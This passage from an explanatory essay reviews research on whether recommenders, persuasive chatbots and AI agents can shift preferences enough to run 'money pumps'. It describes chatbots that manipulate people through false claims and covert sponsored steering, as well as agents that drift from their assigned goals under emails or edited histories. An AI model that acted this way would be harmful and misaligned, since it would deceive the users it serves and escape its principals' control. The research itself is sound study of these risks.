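If the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, converting him over n steps earns −100 + 100(n − 1) points and leaving him alone earns 10n, so converting him scores higher if there are at least three steps. If the system uses the preferences he ends up with, converting him scores higher even over a single step, by 100 points to 10.

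An average doesn't necessarily protect Bob either. Suppose it counts only the selves that come to exist, and gives his original self weight w. Converting him then scores 300 − 600w over three steps and leaving him alone scores 30, so the system will convert him if w is below 0.45.

A defender of scoring each step by current preferences might say that if the scores are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, and that if they seem wrong, the original Bob should have reported a score lower than −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither Bob would have a reason to stop adjusting his scores. Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which is the common-scale problem again.

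The paper then gives a second example with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the system to convert Bob. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so at least one of these judgements has to come from outside the model.

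### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system:

| Objective | What it scores | A problem it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step, by the person's preferences at that step | Converts Bob |
| Final | All steps, by the preferences the person ends up with | Converts Bob, even in one step |
| Initial | All steps, by the preferences the person starts with | Pushes Derek into poetry |
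| Natural shifts | Each step, by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the system may not affect how preferences develop | Often leaves the system doing nothing |
| Myopic | Only the next step, by current preferences | Shows clickbait that costs users' trust later |
| Privileged | All steps, by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's judgement |
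| ParetoUD | Policies that no reachable set of preferences rates below doing nothing | Often leaves the system doing nothing |

Several of these objectives resemble current practice. Recommenders that maximise clicks over time come closest to the real-time objective, and chatbots that learn from people's ratings of finished answers come close to the final one. Systems trained to satisfy a model of someone's preferences that was learned only once resemble the initial objective. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the designers built the model, such a system would keep him one, and would convert him again if he changed his mind.

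The real-time objective would also give a money pump a positive score if it scored each trade separately. The agent with goods A and B gained $1 on each swap by its valuation at the time, so the system would count a $2 gain even though the agent lost $6.

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") to be cautious. A policy qualifies only if every reachable set of preferences rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the system must choose one that can't be improved by one set of preferences without getting worse by another. This rules out a completed money pump, because both valuations rate the two swaps $6 below refusing them. It also protects Bob, whose original preferences rate every step with conspiracy theories 110 points below a step without them, but it leaves Diana on the couch for the same reason.

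Even the ParetoUD objective can have odd results. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant could make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three and so drink two. ParetoUD allows this, although Charlie's daily score by his preferences at the time falls from −1 to −5, because he now worries and misses a higher target. Carroll and colleagues mark this case as hard to judge.

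They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would. They acknowledge that the conclusion also depends on their own moral judgements about which results are acceptable. For a system that might pump its users, though, ParetoUD's caution is no drawback, because no set of preferences favours the pump.

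### Staying near the changes that would happen anyway

In the 2022 simulation of recommenders that drove users towards similar tastes, Carroll and colleagues also tested a way to limit such changes. They penalised a recommender for moving users away from "safe shifts", the changes in preference that the designer trusts. They used two standards for these shifts, the preferences users started with and how those preferences would have developed without the system. Ideally, the second standard would describe a user who could access and take in all content. Since no such user exists, the researchers substituted a recommender that chooses at random.

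The recommender then maximises

r(uₜ) + ν₁ · r(u₀) + ν₂ · r(uₜʳ)

Here r is the value of what the user consumes, judged by their current preferences uₜ, their original preferences u₀, or the preferences uₜʳ they would have had if the recommendations had been random. This is close to Pettigrew's average, except that one of the selves is hypothetical. The researchers gave all three terms equal weight.

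| Preferences used for scoring | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term with penalty | Myopic with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.20 |
| Original | −0.08 | 6.21 | 3.61 |
| With random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | 3.10 |

The penalty worked well by the two standards it was meant to protect, but it reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%, a loss that a company would notice. The myopic recommender with the same penalty kept more engagement but protected users less.

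To use this method on real people, a company would have to predict how a recommender it hasn't yet released would change their preferences. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of what simulated users saw and chose, then trained a penalised recommender on the model instead of the users. It scored 15.52 on the three standards combined, almost as high as the 16.05 for one trained on the simulated users themselves. But the model relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and a company can't check the model's estimates against real preferences because nobody observes those directly.

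The random recommender is also a questionable standard. In the simulation, it influenced users' tastes too, moving them in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. Any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the penalty discourages some changes that people would welcome, such as discovering opera through a good recommendation, which moves someone away from both standards.

### Ignoring effects that pass through preferences

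In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to avoid judging which preferences are good. They call a part of the world, such as a user's preferences, "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. They train the system to count only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

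In the video app, showing celebrity quarrels gets more clicks than showing cookery only because it changes the user's taste. A path-specific objective scores the clips as if her taste had stayed the same. Under that scoring, quarrels get 0.3T clicks over T rounds and cookery gets 0.5T, so the app shows cookery however long it runs.

The system can still respond to changes it didn't seek. In a small test, an agent could take a long path for 1 point or a short one for 10, but a person was standing on the short one. An ordinary agent pushed the person into a river and collected the 10 points. The path-specific agent took the long path. But the researchers made some of its moves random, and if a random move pushed the person into the river, the agent then took the short path. Similarly, the video app would start showing quarrels if the user acquired a taste for them from her friends, or if the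 app had given her the taste by accident.

To calculate the objective, designers need a causal model of how recommendations, preferences and clicks affect one another, and a default for how preferences would otherwise develop. For the default, they could assume that preferences stay fixed, follow a forecast, or change as they would under some trusted policy. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't measure the effect designers need, because it combines the clips a user saw with the preferences she would have had if she had seen something else, and nobody can observe both in the same person. A simulation can calculate this effect, but only as accurately as it represents the user.

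Someone must also decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues treat users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the platform, since a platform can earn loyalty by giving good service. But a habit like the coffee drinker's could also look like loyalty.

The method also assumes that preferences are stable, meaning that the system is unlikely to do harm by changing them unintentionally. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where readers always become more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy but didn't stop it, and even completely random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to change people therefore isn't enough if the content they like best also happens to change them, as when the articles that most interest someone would also radicalise them.

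### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that both methods ignore whether the user welcomes the change. They recommend learning people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out on good food. A recommender that kept his tastes as they were, or ignored its own effect on them, would not help him.

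People also care about how their preferences change. The mushroom hater might welcome a series of good recipes and resent a campaign of hidden advertising, even if both gave him the same taste for mushrooms. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change the user and ask permission before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content. A recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone who watched a few musicals from the 1970s could then say whether those choices reflect a lasting taste.

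Asking the agent's permission before persuading it would stop the pump with goods A and B if the exploiter had to describe the whole transaction. After the first swap, the agent would learn that the proposed persuasion would make it pay another $3 to return to A. At that point it would value B at $14 and A at only $10, so it would refuse. But it might well say yes to a vaguer question, such as whether it would like to learn more about A.

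The proposal relies on predictions that current systems may not be able to make, and Ashton and Franklin report no experiment. It also defers to the preferences the person has at the time of asking, which an earlier recommendation may already have changed. The model with changing rewards doesn't yet resolve this problem, because its reward functions score the system's actions and can't directly score a change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such scores.

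Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could also change the meta-preferences and then get permission honestly. They say it is unknown how easy this would be, but they consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. If meta-preferences are also stable under deliberate influence, needing permission would raise the exploiter's cost of persuasion. But Alice's assistant changed that kind of wish when it soothed her worries until she no longer minded eating badly.

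## How far persuasion and recommendation move people's preferences

Alice, her assistant, and the users in the simulated recommenders are all imaginary. To run a money pump on real people, an exploiter would have to change their preferences enough that they would pay the fee, and do so before they leave or find a better offer. The change would have to last until they pay. The exploiter would then have to make them want the original good back, because otherwise the exploiter has only made an ordinary sale.

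Researchers who study persuasion and recommendation rarely ask what people would pay, so the size of a change in preference is usually harder to judge than its speed.

### Fourteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 online participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

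| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a debater's typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

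A pump works only if people change sides, and an average shift of 13 points doesn't guarantee that they will. But among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human. Some of those who switched would probably have crossed the midpoint anyway, since people don't always give the same rating twice.

These conversations probably changed what people believed about a policy more than what they wanted from one, because the researchers had told the AI to persuade by giving information. False claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. When more of the claims were false, participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

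The fourth experiment used real money and had 2,888 participants. They received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking for about ten minutes with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. On average, participants who talked with the AI gave 21p more than the control group, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 7p more.

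This change was quick and cost the donors money, but it was small in absolute terms, partly because nobody could give more than £1. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, so each ten-minute conversation cost about £23 and raised an extra 7p. An exploiter could profit much more easily by using an AI that produces messages for a tiny fraction of that price.

About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. They could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation with either the AI or a canvasser, so there is no sign that the AI made people more generous to the charity beyond their immediate choice.

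### Shopping assistants

Shopping is closer to the pump with goods A and B, because people choose between things they can own. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, and the rest talked with a chatbot based on one of five leading language models.

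| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The accuracy figure is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted, with participants who noticed no bias scored as zero. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) had already found that a conversational AI could shift consumers' choices without their noticing.

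Salvi and colleagues then offered each participant $1 in place of the chosen book. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. They conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, reasoning that people who had merely gone along with a recommendation would have taken the cash more often.

The offer doesn't quite test this, because it compares the chosen book with a dollar rather than with the book the person would otherwise have picked. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of participants preferred $1 to the book they chose. If most of the books were worth less than a dollar to them, the difference in value between any two may have been only a few cents. A chatbot could then change many people's choices while barely changing how much they valued each book, and an exploiter could charge no more than a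 few cents for a swap.

How the chatbots persuaded people also suggests that tastes changed little. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to its descriptions of the other books or made those books sound dull. These tactics affect what a shopper knows about the alternatives, and a fair description from someone else might undo their effect.

When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the $1 offer, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again. The experiment took about 11 minutes and had no follow-up, so it can't show whether anyone's taste in books changed.

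### Persuading people and persuading them back

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory and then reversed the increase. The 1,092 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed then argued for the theory with some of them and against it with others. Among those who heard the case for it, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

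Suppose that a participant's rating is also the price in cents at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the theory is true. Someone who starts at the average of 55 would buy the ticket for up to about 69 cents after the first conversation and sell it for about 49 cents after the second. They would lose up to 19 cents and end up without a ticket, as they began. This works like the bicycle trade, except that the person's belief changes instead of their taste. Nobody sold such tickets, though, and survey ratings may be a poor guide to what people would bet.

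By this calculation, the shift was quick, reversible within one sitting, and large enough for an exploiter to charge small fees. But it would be hard to repeat, because the researchers reversed the belief by revealing that the chatbot had lied, and a participant who has just learned this is unlikely to trust the chatbot again. The exploiter might get around this by using a second chatbot that seemed unrelated to the first.

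The shift also depended heavily on false claims. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate information. With that instruction, it raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for a theory, but still lowered it by 11 points when arguing against one.

A shift can also wear off by itself. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants to rate the policy proposals again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4.

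*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) also reports on later effects. It describes conversations with 472 people after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and 1,042 people after the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, all of whom held conspiratorial views about the event. Talking with an AI reduced these beliefs more than an unrelated chat or a fact sheet did. One to two months later, the participants were also less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories, but only in some of the analyses.

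When the effect of persuasion fades on its own, the exploiter can avoid paying to reverse it. Suppose someone owns A and prefers it to B by $4. The exploiter persuades them to prefer B by $4, sells them the swap for $3, and waits. When the effect wears off, the person will pay another $3 to get A back. If f is the fee for each swap and k is the cost of each shift in preference, a round trip earns 2f − k instead of 2f − 2k. With shifts that cost $4, the exploiter makes $2 per round trip instead of losing $2. However, the wait may last months, and by then the person may have grown attached to B.

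### Experiments with feeds

Recommenders usually work more slowly than a persuasive conversation and don't argue for anything. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,965 active American users of the social network X in the summer of 2023. X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers paid each participant to use one of the two, chosen at random, for about seven weeks.

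Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

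Among people who had already been using the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they continue to see in the chronological feed. This suggests such a shift is hard to reverse just by removing its cause. But the two results come from separate groups, which may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Nobody tested whether people whose views had just changed would change back, or whether a feed that favoured the other side would have reversed the effect.

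Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, found much less change on a copy of YouTube. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments about gun control and the minimum wage. In three of these, participants watched a first video and then chose up to four more from sets of four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others two of the four did.

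The more slanted recommendations had almost no effect on people's opinions after an average of 23 minutes. The exceptions came from one experiment on the minimum wage, where conservatives moved 0.03 in the conservative direction on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 in the same direction. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos, and those whose videos became steadily more extreme changed their opinions no more than those whose videos didn't.

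This null result is informative because the experiments were large enough to detect average effects of about 0.02 to 0.04. In some comparisons, the choice of first video also measurably affected moderates' opinions, so those opinions could be moved. But Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects that build up over months or occur only in a small group of susceptible people. Getting three like-minded recommendations instead of two is also a much weaker push than spending 14 minutes with a chatbot that argues for one view.

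Other experiments change how a feed treats conflict. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several new ranking methods on 9,386 participants across different platforms for six months. One method replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A separate experiment ran on X during the 2024 American election. Commenting on it, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while targeting hostility has a measurable effect, at least in the short term.

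All these feed experiments concern politics, so they don't show how far a feed can change what people would pay for a bicycle or a coat. Those preferences may be easier to influence than views on gun control.

### What clicks can't show

A platform has far more data than these researchers, but its click records don't measure taste directly. Suppose the video app shows a user 20 clips of celebrity quarrels in January and 60 in June, and she clicks on 30% of them in both months. Her clicks rise from 6 to 18 even though her taste hasn't changed.

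Dividing clicks by the number of clips shown removes this error but leaves another. By June, the app may have learned which quarrels interest her, so she might click on 45% of them only because it picks ones she finds more interesting. Liu and colleagues' experiments show how much the videos offered affect what people choose. With slanted recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos about 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose conservative ones about 12 points more often. If everyone had picked at random, the slanted recommendations would have raised both shares by about 12 points.

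The user's taste might also have changed without the app, perhaps because a friend follows celebrity news. To measure the app's effect, a researcher could randomly choose some users to see few quarrels for six months and then show everyone the same test clips. If the rate of clicking on quarrels rose from 30% to 40% in this group and from 30% to 45% among the other users, the extra quarrels would account for only 5 points of the other users' 15-point rise.

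*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment in which Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each and, for five weeks, recommended a different category of programmes more often to each group. The experiment shows how recommendations affect what people watch at the time. It didn't test whether people came to like the category more, which would require comparing the groups afterwards, when they were all getting the same recommendations.

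It is difficult to tell whether an intervention changed people's preferences when the recommender keeps learning, because its recommendations also change in response to what people did during the intervention. In the field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a temporary campaign for a social cause changed the categories of content in people's feeds, and people stayed more engaged with the platform after the campaign ended. If someone keeps watching documentaries after a campaign, they may have acquired a taste for them, or the app may be showing them more documentaries.

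The control group can also distort the results. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that companies usually test a new algorithm on a small share of users while everyone else keeps the old one. The old algorithm still shapes what becomes popular, what creators make and what data future models learn from, so the test may misjudge what would happen if everyone had the new one. A change in taste that spread to both groups also wouldn't show up as a difference between them.

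### The missing round trip

None of these experiments took people through a full cycle in which they changed their minds, traded, changed back and traded again. Costello and colleagues changed beliefs in both directions but sold participants nothing. The donors to Save the Children gave up real money but had no chance to buy anything back. The e-book readers could reconsider their choice only by taking a dollar, and nobody charged them to swap one book for another. On this evidence, a money pump that works by changing people's preferences remains a theoretical possibility.

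Salvi and colleagues' shop could be adapted to test whether this kind of money pump works on people. Each participant would start with a book and a few dollars. A chatbot would recommend a different book and charge 25 cents for the swap, then praise the original book and charge another 25 cents to return it. Since some people might swap out of curiosity, a control group would get the same offers from a chatbot that described every book neutrally. The researchers would also have to consider whether participants had enjoyed the conversation enough to justify the 50 cents. A second round would be the most informative, because participants would remember having paid to give up the book that the chatbot was now offering to sell back to them.

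## How stable the preferences of language models are within a conversation

The customer in such a bookshop could also be an AI agent that buys books for someone. Researchers have mostly studied whether a language model's preferences are coherent at a single moment. They know less about whether those preferences last through a conversation, which matters more for a money pump that works by changing them.

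### Forced choices and cycles

Researchers measure a model's preferences by making it choose between many pairs of options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing on descriptions of 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". They presented pairs in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first, and recorded how often it chose each option.

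They then fitted a utility model. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x about 84% of the time. If the fitted numbers predict the choices well, the model behaves as if it had one slightly noisy ranking.

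Mazeika and colleagues also drew random sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's choices formed a cycle, like the candidate's preferences over the three contracts. A model that chose at random between the outcomes in each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The rate fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1% for the largest.

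These models' answers had no consequences for them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the task they chose, such as answering one of two questions from the website Quora. More capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. But some models strongly favoured one position on the page, which makes their choices look random when researchers shuffle the options. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and a statistically insignificant −0.25 for a set of professional tasks. The trend for professional tasks may therefore mostly reflect position bias in less capable models.

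Measured preferences also don't always affect how well a model performs. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a test that kept the task the same and changed only whether success would lead to an outcome the model ranked high or low. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, this made no reliable difference to performance. But a money pump depends on which trades an agent accepts, and forced choices are more like trades than effort is.

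### What a low cycle rate can miss

A model may have few cycles among a fixed list of outcomes and still choose incoherently when offered a slightly better version of one of them. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and made a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Suppose a model prefers A to B, and an improved version, A⁺, to A. If it then picks B over A⁺, its preferences form a cycle that testing only A and B would miss.

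Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 model versions on 100 ladders, each a series of options ordered from worse to better, and 30 fixed statements. When a model compared two rungs of the same ladder, it picked the better one 97% of the time on average. But when it compared each rung with a fixed statement, its chance of choosing the rung rose or stayed level at every step up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on this measure, at 80.1%, when it reasoned before answering. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 54.1%. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score to 58.6%.

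This is a strict test, because a single dip in six steps counts as a failure. If the steps were independent, a dip at about 8% of them would produce the average score. The models therefore usually moved in the right direction, but an exploiter can search for the exceptions and trade only on those.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) offer an explanation for the cycles. They asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If its choices came from one ranking plus random noise, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for any single ranking to explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

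Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several coherent rankings. A model that uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, like the three blocs of voters behind the committed democrat's cycle, will pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. For the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, was 1.0 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.6 for human respondents.

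An exploiter who could control which ranking the model used could pump it like the cyclist who thinks first of Saturday's race and then of her bad back. But the mixture models the switching as random, so it doesn't show that anyone could control it. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

Models' financial choices are closer to those of the rational agent in economics textbooks. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between assets with different expected returns and risks. All twelve were risk averse, and their choices were almost perfectly transitive. But the strength of a preference could change when the researchers moved an option to another position or added a third asset that was worse in every respect. An exploiter could use such a decoy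 to strengthen a model's preference for one good over another and so charge more for a swap. The decoy could reverse the model's choice, however, only if the model valued the two goods almost equally to begin with, which limits the fee.

### The same question in another setting

These tests mostly measure coherence in one setting. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C at the start of a conversation, then reverses the ranking after talking with a salesman for an hour. A researcher who tested the model only at the start or only at the end would find no cycles in its preferences. The salesman could still sell it A before the reversal and C afterwards, or buy A back once the model had come to dislike it.

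Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results held under translation, rewording and unrelated text before the question, but none of these changed the task the model was doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models the same questions in five settings: on their own, and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They collected over 1.2 million choices. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but rankings within a subject often changed. The rate at which a model would exchange one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

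An exploiter could profit if the exchange rate between two goods shifted that much. Suppose an agent considers A worth 10 units of B in one setting and 24.7 in another. The exploiter could buy A from the agent for 11 units in the first setting and sell it back for 24 in the second, leaving the agent with A and 13 fewer units of B. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test any trades, and some of their outcomes concerned human lives, so this example only illustrates the size of the shift.

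Their other experiment, which ranked 15 countries on traits such as culture and democracy, suggests that capable models may be more sensitive to the setting. Changing the setting made a significant difference in 33 of 60 comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in only 15 of 60 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but a low cycle rate doesn't guarantee stability across settings.

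Stability may depend on how clear the model's objective is. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that newer models' choices between gambles vary less with irrelevant details, perhaps because the models calculate expected utility, which gives a single answer. It tentatively suggests that choices are stable when a model can commit to one norm, and less stable when several norms compete, because the model then chooses between them anew in every response and a small change of wording can change the result. If so, an agent told to buy the cheapest bicycle should be harder to pump than one told to buy a nice one.

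### Ten rounds of argument

In-context persuasion means changing an AI agent's behaviour through the content of a conversation, without retraining it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests, had another model argue with them for up to ten rounds, and asked again. They also observed the models' behaviour on tasks where the choice of a tool implied a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism.

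| Model | Changed its stated position after a debate | Changed its stated position after one-sided persuasion | Changed its behaviour after one-sided persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 19.4% |

The models' stated positions changed within the first few rounds, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. Some models changed without anyone arguing with them. xAI's Grok 4, for example, changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions after reading long political texts.

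Geng and colleagues found that persuasion moved GPT-5 about 29 points away from its first answer on a 100-point scale. That is more than twice as far as AI systems moved people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments (13 points). The comparison is rough because the subjects were different and the human figure is relative to a control group. Geng and colleagues counted movement away from the first answer, so random variation between answers would also raise the GPT-5 figure.

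*Model vs. User* (2026) reports that shifts in the values a model expresses can also reverse by themselves within a conversation. In one condition, four methods of steering pushed a model towards valuing power for three or four turns. With one method, the model had returned to its usual emphasis on universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, by the seventh turn. If a preference between goods faded as quickly, an exploiter would have to wait only a few turns, rather than months as with people. However, the values a model expresses may not predict what it would pay for.

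Longer conversations don't necessarily produce ever larger changes. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that the models it tested moved away from the user's instructions only up to a certain level, and that simple reminders of the goal lowered that level.

### Agents that drift from their goals

An AI agent acts on instructions, so its preferences depend on the goal it is pursuing. Its effective goal is the one that best explains what it does at a given point in a conversation, whatever its original instructions said. Goal drift is a gradual departure of the effective goal from the original one.

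Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied how far a language model agent drifted from its assigned goal in a simulated investment firm. The agent's standing instructions, given in the system prompt, were to minimise carbon emissions or to maximise profit. It then received emails and news articles that encouraged the other goal but did not order it to switch. The drift score measured how much the share of its budget invested in stocks that suited its assigned goal fell compared with the share invested without this pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2.

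When simply instructed to maximise profit, four models from 2024 had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift fell greatly when the prompt also told them to ignore emissions completely. In a harder test, agents first pursued profit as a means of reducing emissions later. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly returned to its original goal even after 64.

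To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a filler message of the same length. Most agents drifted much less, so length alone didn't explain it. Next they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Agents with more random strings in their history had higher drift scores, which suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern their history contains. The researchers consider this evidence only suggestive, because most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

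Newer models resist the emails and articles much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in several models from 2025. But many of these models did drift when they had to continue a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Some models stated the correct goal but still failed to sell the wrong stocks. In another test, the researchers reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, and two models consistently kept pursuing the old one.

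Someone who can edit an agent's history may therefore be able to change its effective goal without giving it an argument. The effect's strength varied between repeated runs and between simulations, so results from one setting may not hold in another.

### A new preference, a new role or the same wish to comply

Suppose an agent prefers bicycle A until a salesman talks it into choosing B. It may have acquired a new preference, like the cyclist who came to care more about comfort. It may be playing a different character, since a language model can write as many characters. Or it may have wanted all along to do whatever seems to be expected of it in the conversation, which is now to buy B.

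One way to test the three explanations is to stay in the same conversation, ask about unrelated subjects, and then have the agent's owner say, "Ignore what the salesman wants and choose for yourself." Starting a new conversation wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so it would choose A again under all three.

| Explanation | Choices on unrelated subjects | Choice after the owner's message |
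|---|---|---|
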